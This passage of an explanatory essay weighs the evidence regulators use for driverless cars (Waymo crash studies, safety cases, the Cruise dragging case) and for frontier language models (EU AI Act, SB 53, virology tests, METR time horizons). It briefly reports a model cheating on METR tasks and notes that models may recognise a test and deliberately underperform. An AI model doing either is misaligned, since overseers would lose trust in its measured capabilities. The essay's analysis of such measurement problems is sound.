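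Waymo's employees wrote its crash studies, and the company profits from good results. Waymo's best reply is that outsiders can check most of the work, because it publishes its mileage by area and lists which federal crash reports it counted under each outcome. Teoh and colleagues also judged the reports themselves and still found a large reduction, although Teoh and Kidd had written the checklist with Waymo's researchers.

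Outsiders still have to trust Waymo for the mileage and the original crash reports. An error in the mileage is unlikely to explain the results, since Waymo's injury rate would match the human one only if it had driven less than a fifth of the miles it claims. Unreported crashes are a more realistic worry. Cruise, a competitor, accepted a consent order from NHTSA after failing to fully report a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Waymo answers that its sensors record collisions and that NHTSA can investigate gaps.

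Waymo's cars did not use freeways in the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, but the researchers removed freeways from the human data too, which weakens the objection that Waymo's cars drove on easier roads. But nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's main cities also get little snow, and none of the results can show how its cars would perform on icy freeways.

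Another objection is that the cars are often empty, so fewer people are there to get hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty, and 81 percent of their crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent for occupied cars. This lowers the injury rate, but airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in a Waymo, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82 percent as injury crashes.

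Software changes are harder to account for. Waymo pools all its driverless miles since the service began, including those driven by software versions it no longer uses. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes over its first 10 million miles, it would cause about seven extra crashes, but the overall reduction would fall only from about 82.1 to 81.5 percent, a change that a reader of the headline figure would not notice.

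Waymo replies that splitting the data makes each estimate less certain, and that it checks every new version against a safety case before release. The pooled result has at least been stable. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reported 83 percent fewer airbag crashes over 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco, and the figure for all cities is now 82 percent. Pooling also matters less as the service grows. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by December 2025, so over a third of its total came in the following six months. Waymo could now publish usefully precise injury rates for recent versions.

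### What other companies have published

Regulators making decisions about the whole industry can't judge other companies' cars by Waymo's record. Teoh and colleagues had crash reports from several companies but could calculate rates only for Waymo, because the others published little or no mileage and no national rule required them to. They judged 41 of Cruise's driverless crashes possibly worth reporting to the police, compared with 64 of Waymo's. Cruise appears to have driven far less, which would make its rate higher. Chen and Shladover, who had limited mileage data for both companies in San Francisco, also found a higher crash rate for Cruise. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023.

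Tesla is the most prominent company missing from this evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the IIHS study did not cover Tesla, which is also testing driverless cars. Tesla's best-known safety figures give the miles driven per crash with its driver assistance software switched on. A person supervises that software and can take over when it makes a mistake, so the figures measure the person and the software together. They can't show how often the car would crash without supervision, however many miles they cover.

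*Where ADS Crashes Differ* partly works around missing mileage by comparing the mix of crash types, which is possible for every company that files reports. This can show that an unusually large share of one company's crashes happen at intersections. It can't show how often the cars crash, because a company whose cars crash ten times as often as another's could have the same mix. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) likewise treats incident reports as a way to monitor events, and studies that include mileage as stronger evidence for comparisons.

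Companies with good records have more reason to publish their mileage than companies with bad ones, so voluntary disclosure probably makes the industry look safer than it is. Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its miles by month and location, separately for driverless and supervised cars. They also say that reading each crash description by hand will become unworkable as fleets grow. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the damage threshold for crash reports, bringing it closer to the one police use, but operators still don't have to report their mileage.

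## What regulators of driverless cars accept as evidence

Crash rates come too late for a regulator's first decision. Waymo needed millions of driverless miles to show that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers do, and the cars had to be allowed on the road before they could drive those miles. A regulator therefore needs earlier evidence that predicts how a car will perform in traffic, which makes premise 4 (the score predicts what happens in use) the difficult one.

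### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, companies testing driverless cars in California had to tell the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) how often their software disengaged, meaning it gave up control or the human test driver took over. This measure was attractive because test cars with alert drivers disengage fairly often but seldom crash, so disengagements give regulators data earlier than crashes do.

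California's DMV published the disengagement reports every year, and journalists ranked companies by miles driven per disengagement. For 2019, Baidu came first with 18,050 miles, ahead of Waymo with 13,219. Baidu advertised the result, and Waymo complained that the measure revealed little about what its cars could do. Baidu had driven only about 108,000 miles in California that year, with six disengagements. With so few disengagements, its true rate could have been anywhere from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles per disengagement, so nobody could tell from these figures which company was ahead.

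More data would not have fixed the main problem, which is that a disengagement records what the test driver did, and nobody knows what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. A careful driver who takes over near every school makes the test safer but lowers the company's score. A company can improve its score by testing on empty roads, or by telling its drivers to wait longer before they step in, which is dangerous. Once a company removes the human driver, there are no test-driver takeovers to count.

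California's DMV dropped the reports in the rules it adopted in April 2026. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", partly because companies had to include routine and precautionary takeovers. The industry, which had an obvious interest in reporting less, had opposed expanding the reports, but it was right about this number.

### What California requires now

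Companies now report system failures, hard braking, crashes, miles driven, and "immobilizations", in which a driverless car gets stuck. A takeover by a test driver counts only if a malfunction prevented the software from driving reliably. This removes a lot of noise but may also remove some useful warnings. If every part of the car is working and the software misjudges a gap in traffic, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned.

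A company must also test in two phases, first with a safety driver and then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists a minimum of 50,000 miles per phase for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks.

Fifty thousand miles of driving provides very little evidence about injuries. At the human rate that Waymo uses, about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, a human driver would average 0.19 injury crashes over that distance. A car five times as dangerous would average about one, and would have none nearly 40 percent of the time. The minimum is enough to reveal that a car constantly stalls or brakes for no reason, but not to show that it is as safe as a human driver.

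California therefore also requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use. Besides the permits, robotaxi services need a separate license from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. The new rules did not change the commission's requirements, according to Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

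### How a safety case works

In a hypothetical example, a company wants to run driverless taxis at night in one part of a city. For pedestrians, its safety case might go like this:

1. **Claim.** The company states that its cars will not pose an unreasonable risk to pedestrians on these streets after dark.
2. **Argument.** It breaks the claim into smaller ones. The sensors detect a person in dark clothes from far enough away, the software predicts where the person will walk, the brakes stop the car in time, and the car pulls over safely if a sensor fails.
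3. **Evidence.** Each smaller claim gets its own support. Test images can support the claim about detection, and a test track can support the one about braking. Simulations cover rare situations, and supervised driving helps to show whether the simulations are realistic.
4. **Review.** People outside the team look for gaps. They might notice that the company collected all its night driving in dry weather.
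5. **Updating.** The company revises the case when the software, the streets or the evidence changes. If a car hits somebody in a way the argument had ruled out, part of the argument is wrong, even if the fleet's average is excellent.

A benchmark score can be useful in a safety case because it only has to support one small claim. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, contrasts the safety case approach with a single performance figure that every car must meet. The disadvantage of a safety case is that the company writes the argument and chooses the evidence. Two safety cases are also hard to compare without a common score, and the outcome depends heavily on the reviewer.

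California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the safety case to cover five areas: functional safety (what happens when a part fails), the safety of the intended function (what happens when everything works but the design can't handle the conditions, such as low sun shining into a camera), AI safety, cybersecurity and operations.

The DMV weakened the requirement while drafting it. It feared that the full evidence would be too technical and voluminous, so companies only have to submit a "comprehensive description" of the safety case and its evidence. It also dropped a proposal to require a revised version within 10 business days of any material change. Companies now submit one when they apply for a permit or an expansion, or when the DMV asks.

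A reviewer with only a description can check whether the argument makes sense, but not whether the evidence is sound. The DMV can request more information and consult outside experts, so the quality of the review will depend on how often it does so. Without the 10-day rule, the DMV may also be reading about software that the company has since replaced.

### The UN regulation and US federal law

On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulations for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. One, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as UN Regulation 185, is for countries whose authorities approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, is also open to countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their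 own vehicles.

According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the second text requires a safety case, a company system for managing safety, and monitoring after the cars are on the road. Manufacturers must also test in simulation, on a track and in real traffic. The UN regulation also combines these kinds of evidence, and its general standard is that the cars be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".

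The UK government expects Regulation 185 to come into force in early 2027, so no car has yet had to meet it. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, welcomed the regulations in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but cautioned that they are a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

US federal law requires much less before a car goes on the road. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, sets standards for things like brakes and airbags, but has none for how well software drives. It can investigate crashes and require recalls afterwards. In February 2026 Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, stressed the "critical role of federal leadership" to the Senate Commerce Committee (*Written Testimony*, 2026). The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill of the same year, would require manufacturers to have a safety case. Congress was still considering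 legislation in mid-2026, when lawyers writing on Inside Global Tech described "legislative momentum". Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must decide whether a car can drive itself "safely and legally", guided by a statement of safety principles. The Act requires these principles to aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government published a draft of the principles in June 2026 and consulted on it until September 9, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

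The UK Government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) treats a careful and competent driver as better than the average driver, because the average includes impaired and distracted people. When an earlier government proposed holding self-driving cars to this standard, 56 percent of respondents supported it and 39 percent opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, and others doubted that cars could meet this one.

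Some people asked for a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government declined, mainly because British trials are too small to show whether a car meets one. Britain has about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles, so a trial would need to cover roughly 600 million miles without a death by RAND's formula. Crash figures are also retrospective, so they would not exist when the minister had to decide on a new car.

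The draft instead lists ten principles, most of which describe behaviour an assessor can look for, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The government reasons that cars which behave like careful and competent drivers will, together, be as safe as such drivers. This is premise 4, which is weaker for software than for people. A driving examiner who watches a learner for 40 minutes can assume that the learner will also recognise a pedestrian carrying a mattress, but would have to check whether software does. The government acknowledges that driverless cars may bring different risks, and it also plans to accept evidence from simulations, tracks and roads.

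The consultation paper also gives about the right weight to Waymo's crash and insurance studies. It cites them as evidence that current driverless cars can outperform average drivers, but warns that the results come from one company, outside the UK. The tenth principle would make such evidence harder to use for a British permit, because it would require any comparison with human drivers to represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Nobody yet has a good crash rate for that group. The government could still set a numerical target for its annual review of cars already on the road, where data would at least accumulate.

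Companies have been able to apply for permits to run driverless passenger services since May 2026, but London's first robotaxi service, which uses Wayve's software and Uber's app, had not applied by September. In *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, Popa (2026) explained that the service's cars are licensed as private hire vehicles, which must have a human driver.

### Crash studies in city debates

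Philadelphia's city council held a hearing on Waymo's plans in May 2026. Waymo sent a written statement but no witness. It cited studies of 170 million driverless miles showing 92 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

The figure addressed only some of the objections. Council members also worried about jobs and their lack of control, according to WHYY's *Philadelphia officials question city’s lack of power over driverless cars* (2026), and about 100 people rallied outside City Hall. Nobody from Waymo was there to answer questions about how well safety results from mostly warm cities would carry over to a Philadelphia winter.

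The council could not have acted on an answer, because a 2022 state law gives Pennsylvania's transport department the power to certify driverless cars as safe. A city official told the hearing that Philadelphia was "entirely preempted". The evidence that matters is therefore what the state department asks for before it issues a permit.

Waymo has driven many of the miles behind its results in Los Angeles. In April 2026 the Los Angeles City Council (2026) took up a different kind of evidence, committee reports on federal investigations of Waymo by NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious accidents. Investigators can examine a particular fault that may barely affect an average crash rate.

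Crash data would be only part of the evidence for allowing driverless passenger services in London, because a company with an excellent injury record could still add to traffic or fail to serve wheelchair users. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses six criteria for consenting to these services: road danger, the mayor's transport strategy, congestion, accessibility, passengers' personal safety and how the cars deal with emergency services.

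### What the pedestrian detection papers could support

Opponents of driverless cars cite research as finding that the cars are worse at detecting darker-skinned people and children. This finding comes mainly from two papers, neither of which tested a driverless car.

In 2019 researchers at Georgia Tech ran eight image recognition systems on street footage from New York and three Californian cities. The systems were about 5 percent less accurate for pedestrians with darker skin, even after the researchers accounted for daylight and weather, according to Smart Cities Dive. Following a report in Vox, Axios wrote in *How human bias seeps into autonomous vehicles' AI* (2019) that the study suggested driverless cars were more likely to hit Black people.

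Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested eight widely studied pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images. On average, the miss rate was 19.67 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and 7.52 points higher for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned people. The gap between men and women was 1.1 points. The skin tone gap grew from 7.14 points by day to 9.86 at night.

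The age result came from four datasets with 591 labelled children and 19,524 adults. Only one of the datasets had skin tone labels, with 789 darker-skinned people and 2,724 lighter-skinned ones. Li and colleagues later retitled the paper *Bias Behind the Wheel*, and the revised abstract leads with the gap for children and no longer reports a gap for skin tone.

The original finding, about research detectors, had already been applied to automated vehicles in general and then to Waymo's cars. The Argument's *No, Waymos aren't racist* traced the claim about Waymo to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, which had written that studies showed "automated vehicles" were less able to detect people of colour and children. The group linked to no studies, but the article's writer searched for some and found the 2023 preprint.

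Waymo replied to the preprint that it doesn't rely on camera images alone, Biometric Update reported. Its cars also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and neither relies on seeing a person's skin colour. The papers also scored detection on single images, whereas a car gets many. For both reasons, a gap in detection doesn't necessarily mean a gap in crashes. But the first reason doesn't apply to a company such as Tesla, which relies on cameras, and Waymo's answer would be more convincing if it published detection rates for children. Its crash record includes seven injury crashes with pedestrians, too few to show whether risk differs by age or skin colour.

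The papers therefore gave regulators a good reason to ask manufacturers to test their own cars, but no evidence that any deployed car was more likely to hit a particular group. British advisers had already suggested something similar in the UK Government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022). They expected racial bias to be a smaller problem than in facial recognition, but recommended that every safety case report how well the training data match the places where the car will drive. They noted that wheelchair users might be rare in such data. The draft safety principles of 2026 would also require cars to avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group, so a manufacturer would need evidence about the risk its own car poses to different groups.

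### When an incident outweighs the average

In 2023 Cruise reported that its cars had 54 percent fewer collisions over their first million driverless miles than human drivers would have had in similar conditions. On October 2 of that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

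The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It found that the cars were not safe for the public. It also found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, because officials had not learned of the dragging when they first met the company. Lawyers hired by Cruise later concluded that its staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

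The crash revealed a fault in the software that every car in Cruise's fleet ran. The car did not detect that a person was underneath it. When Cruise recalled 950 cars to fix the fault, it estimated that the fault could cause a serious collision once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, and a fault this rare had only about a 5 to 40 percent chance of appearing over that distance. Cruise could have argued that one crash hardly changed its average and that suspending a fleet with fewer collisions would lead to more injuries, but its good record was only weak evidence that the fault was absent.

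Cruise's failure to disclose was at least as serious, because the DMV depended on the company for much of what it knew about the cars. If a regulator can't trust a company's account of one crash, it has little reason to trust the crash rate the company reports.

Injury statistics don't capture every failure, since a stalled car may block a fire engine without injuring anyone. On December 20, 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stalled in the road. At a later hearing described by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologised and explained that a surge in requests for remote help had delayed its responses, including on its hotline for emergency crews. City officials complained that firefighters and police were having to move the cars.

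San Francisco's transportation authority has since pressed for more data and for permits that depend on performance. Under the April 2026 rules, the DMV collects reports of stuck cars and can limit a fleet's size, its speed, where it drives and in what weather, without suspending the whole service.

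## Capability tests and the legal duties of language model developers

High scores on capability tests can bring extra legal duties for the companies that build the most advanced language models, whereas a driverless car company needs good safety results to get a permit.

Capability tests measure what a model can do, including things that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Neither the EU nor California sets a score that a model must reach before a company may sell it. The results affect which safeguards a developer needs and what it has to tell regulators. Regulators can use scores this way with weaker evidence than they would need to approve a model, because the first duty is often just to examine the model more closely.

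### Which models the EU's strictest rules cover

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". The stricter rules apply to a model if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

Engineers estimate the number of operations as roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 2.4 × 10^25 operations, so the model exceeds the threshold before anyone has tested it.

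Benchmarks matter more for models below the threshold. The European Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk after considering criteria in an annex to the Act. These cover the model's size, training data, training compute, input and output types, benchmark and evaluation results, and number of business and individual users. Under the benchmark criterion, officials can also consider how autonomous the model is, how easily it learns new tasks and which tools it can use. The annex sets no minimum benchmark scores.

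A developer above the training-compute threshold can argue that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk, and poor benchmark results would help that argument. Training compute is harder to manipulate than benchmark scores, because making a model answer questions badly lowers its score without changing the compute used to train it. But compute is a crude measure of ability, since better training methods now let companies build capable models with less of it. The Commission can change the threshold and add benchmarks to keep up with these improvements.

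Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate those models with up-to-date methods, including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. They must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began on August 2, 2025. According to the European Commission, developers must also notify it when they know they are building such a model.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can now demand documents, get access to a model to run its own evaluation, and order corrective measures (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can also fine a developer €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, which are separate from those for general-purpose models, until December 2027 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the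 microscope*, 2026).

The European Commission's AI Office can check a developer's results itself if it has enough staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves open what a good evaluation looks like. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details, and most of the relevant companies have signed it. It names four risks that signatories must always assess:

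- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- help with cyberattacks
- loss of human control over AI
- harmful manipulation of people

Under the Code, a developer defines tiers of capability for each risk in advance, tests the model, and decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin. It reports its reasoning to the AI Office. The tests can include question sets, simulated tasks, attacks by experts, and trials of whether people achieve more with the model than without it. Testers should try about as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out what the model can do, which is called elicitation.

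A hypothetical company might define a capability tier as "the model gives a novice substantial help in making a dangerous virus". It could decide to treat any model that beats the average expert on a test of laboratory troubleshooting as having reached that tier until better evidence shows otherwise. The company would then have to add safeguards, such as filters that block certain biology questions.

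The company chose both the test and the cutoff in this example. The Code allows this for a good reason, since any score set in 2025 would probably be useless by now. But it also lets the company that pays for the safeguards make the first choice between too many alarms and too few (premise 6), and the AI Office has to challenge a bad choice afterwards.

### California's SB 53 and proposals for mandatory testing

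California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, so the 400-billion-parameter model above would be exempt. The main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

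California's SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. A developer that runs poor tests but describes them honestly could comply with much of it, whereas the EU can object to the tests themselves. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach to SB 53 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would go further. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make developers take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing an advanced model, and would fine those that don't comply at least $1 million a day. The department would have to decide which results matter, a question that the EU and California have largely left to companies. Like other pending bills, the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

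### What general benchmarks leave out

A developer can't assess the Code's four risks with the benchmarks that companies usually advertise. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into the capabilities and tendencies listed in the Code. The six included MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, a newer test of expert knowledge. The table shows how many questions had any link to each risk and how many tested one of the abilities most directly involved in it.

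| Risk | Any link | Direct test of a central ability |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 642 on persuading or deceiving people |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 17 on capabilities related to such weapons |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 31 on attacking computer systems |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0 on evading human oversight |

The figure for manipulation is so large because it includes every question that might reveal a "tendency to hallucinate" (state falsehoods as fact). A history question in MMLU usually counts because the model might get it wrong, even though such a mistake has very little to do with manipulating people.

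A model was a practical judge because people could hardly have classified nearly 200,000 questions by hand. Prandi and colleagues checked their judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, against experts' labels on 597 questions. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Those scores are weak evidence about rare categories. If the corpus really has 17 questions about weapons capabilities, a random sample of 597 would contain on average about 0.05 of them, so the check could not measure how well the judge recognises such questions. Prandi and colleagues argue that the zeros would hold even with a significant margin of error, but their validation can't establish this.

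Prandi and colleagues count 115,700 questions for MMLU, which has nearly 16,000. The other 99,800 or so are practice questions supplied with the benchmark for training models, so more than half of their corpus is not test material. Prandi and colleagues also left out biology tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, although their own survey of company documents lists both OpenAI and Anthropic as using them.

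The study is therefore good evidence that the AI Office can learn almost nothing about weapons or loss of control from a high MMLU score. The study excluded many of the tests that developers use for these risks, so it is poor evidence for the paper's claim that developers are "flying blind".

### From a virology test to company safeguards

Jasper Götting and colleagues introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the SecureBio tests, in April 2025. It has 322 questions, some with images, about what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure and how to fix it. They focus on practical knowledge that virologists tend to learn at work and that is hard to find online.

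Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent and did better than 94 percent of the experts.

The Virology Capabilities Test soon became part of companies' safety decisions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, including filters for weapons-related questions and better protection against theft of the model. The test was one of several biology evaluations in Anthropic's report on Opus 4. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need the safeguards, though it had not established this. OpenAI, which also used SecureBio's virology questions, took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July.

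The result reached governments through the International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by some 30 countries, which cited the comparison with virologists. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 names the test, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon. Models beat experts on the test, but that doesn't settle whether they can give such assistance, because answering an expert's questions is a different task from helping a beginner complete an experiment.

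### Whether novices do better in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this second task directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, included o3 and Claude Opus 4, and had their safety filters off.

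Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

| Share of people who succeeded | With models | Internet only |
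|---|---|---|
| Three central tasks, as the researchers assumed in planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Three central tasks, as outside forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Three central tasks, actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells, actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only four people with models and five without completed the central tasks. This rules out an effect as large as the researchers had assumed, but with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a smaller one. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

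Other results favoured the models. People who had them were further ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

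The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and suggested the wrong materials. An expert might have noticed these errors, but novices usually can't. Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching. Some participants may also have used the models badly, since 40 percent of those with access never uploaded a photo. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

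In Anthropic's own trial of Opus 4, by contrast, small groups wrote a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with the model scored 63 percent on average, against 25 percent for those without it. Across these studies, models beat experts on written questions, raised the scores of novices' plans by a factor of about 2.5, and had no clear effect on whether novices completed the laboratory work. These measures are not directly comparable, but the benefit seems to be smaller for laboratory work than for written tasks.

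More trials could show where novices lose the benefit of a model's help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studied 57 novices on eight benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Such a trial can show whether novices get correct answers from a model, but only a laboratory trial can show whether they can then put those answers into practice.

Premise 4, that a score predicts what happens in use, therefore fails if we read the virology result as a measure of how much a model helps an amateur. This doesn't undermine Anthropic's decision, since the company claimed only that it could not rule the danger out. The trial by Hong and colleagues doesn't rule it out either, and they warn against treating their result as a worst case, partly because models and tools have improved since 2025.

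### What a low score shows

A model that answers hard virology questions correctly, without having memorised the answers, has the knowledge. A low score may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that the testers phrased the questions badly, gave it no search tool or allowed it only one attempt. The model may also have refused to answer, or recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

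The number of attempts alone can make a large difference to whether someone sees a model succeed. If a model succeeds at a task 10 percent of the time, a tester who tries once has a 90 percent chance of seeing it fail. An attacker who tries 20 times, and can tell when an answer works, has about an 88 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^20).

A developer that wants to skip a safeguard because its model scored low on a capability test should have to show how hard it tried to get a high score. It should have given the model good tools and many attempts, and tested a version that doesn't refuse. Failure on easy tasks is more reassuring than failure on hard ones, because a model that can't answer textbook questions even with this help is unlikely to guide anyone through an experiment.

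A high score on a capability test is strong evidence that a model has an ability, but much weaker evidence of harm. It is enough to justify closer scrutiny of the model, and sometimes a temporary safeguard, but usually not a ban.

### METR's measure of task length

A question set is also a poor test of whether a model can carry out a long project by itself. The nonprofit METR measures this with the "time horizon", which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task that it is predicted to have a 50 percent chance of completing, where length is the time a human expert needs.

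METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50 percent horizon and b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 40 hours and an illustrative b of 0.8, the model would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 7 hours, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 8 minutes. METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons, because measuring them well would take many more short tasks. The example still shows why a model with a "one-week" horizon can't be left to do a week of important work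 unsupervised.

The figures have risen fast. Those for Claude models come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the June figures from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The latest figure comes from a report in The Information, cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

| Model | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
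| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | 11.3 to over 270 hours, no reliable figure |
| GPT-6 Astra (November 2026) | about a work week |

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those runs as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Only five of the 228 tasks in the older set take people 16 hours or more, so METR added much longer ones in its November update. In that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

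The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. The 2025 paper extrapolated that models would reach a horizon of one month of work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes about two more doublings, so at the current rate models would reach that horizon around mid-2027.

METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human task times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, while counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and could double the 80 percent horizons.

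Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in human time. A law that imposed duties at exactly 40 hours would depend heavily on statistical choices about how human time relates to difficulty, so time horizons are better suited to showing regulators how soon they need to be ready.

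It is more doubtful that the horizon predicts performance at real work. METR says its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, with clear goals and automatic scoring. Its November update added tasks that require judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason not to read the horizon as the length of job that AI can take over, but it doesn't show that progress on METR's tasks is unreal.

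### How the task-length measure reached policy

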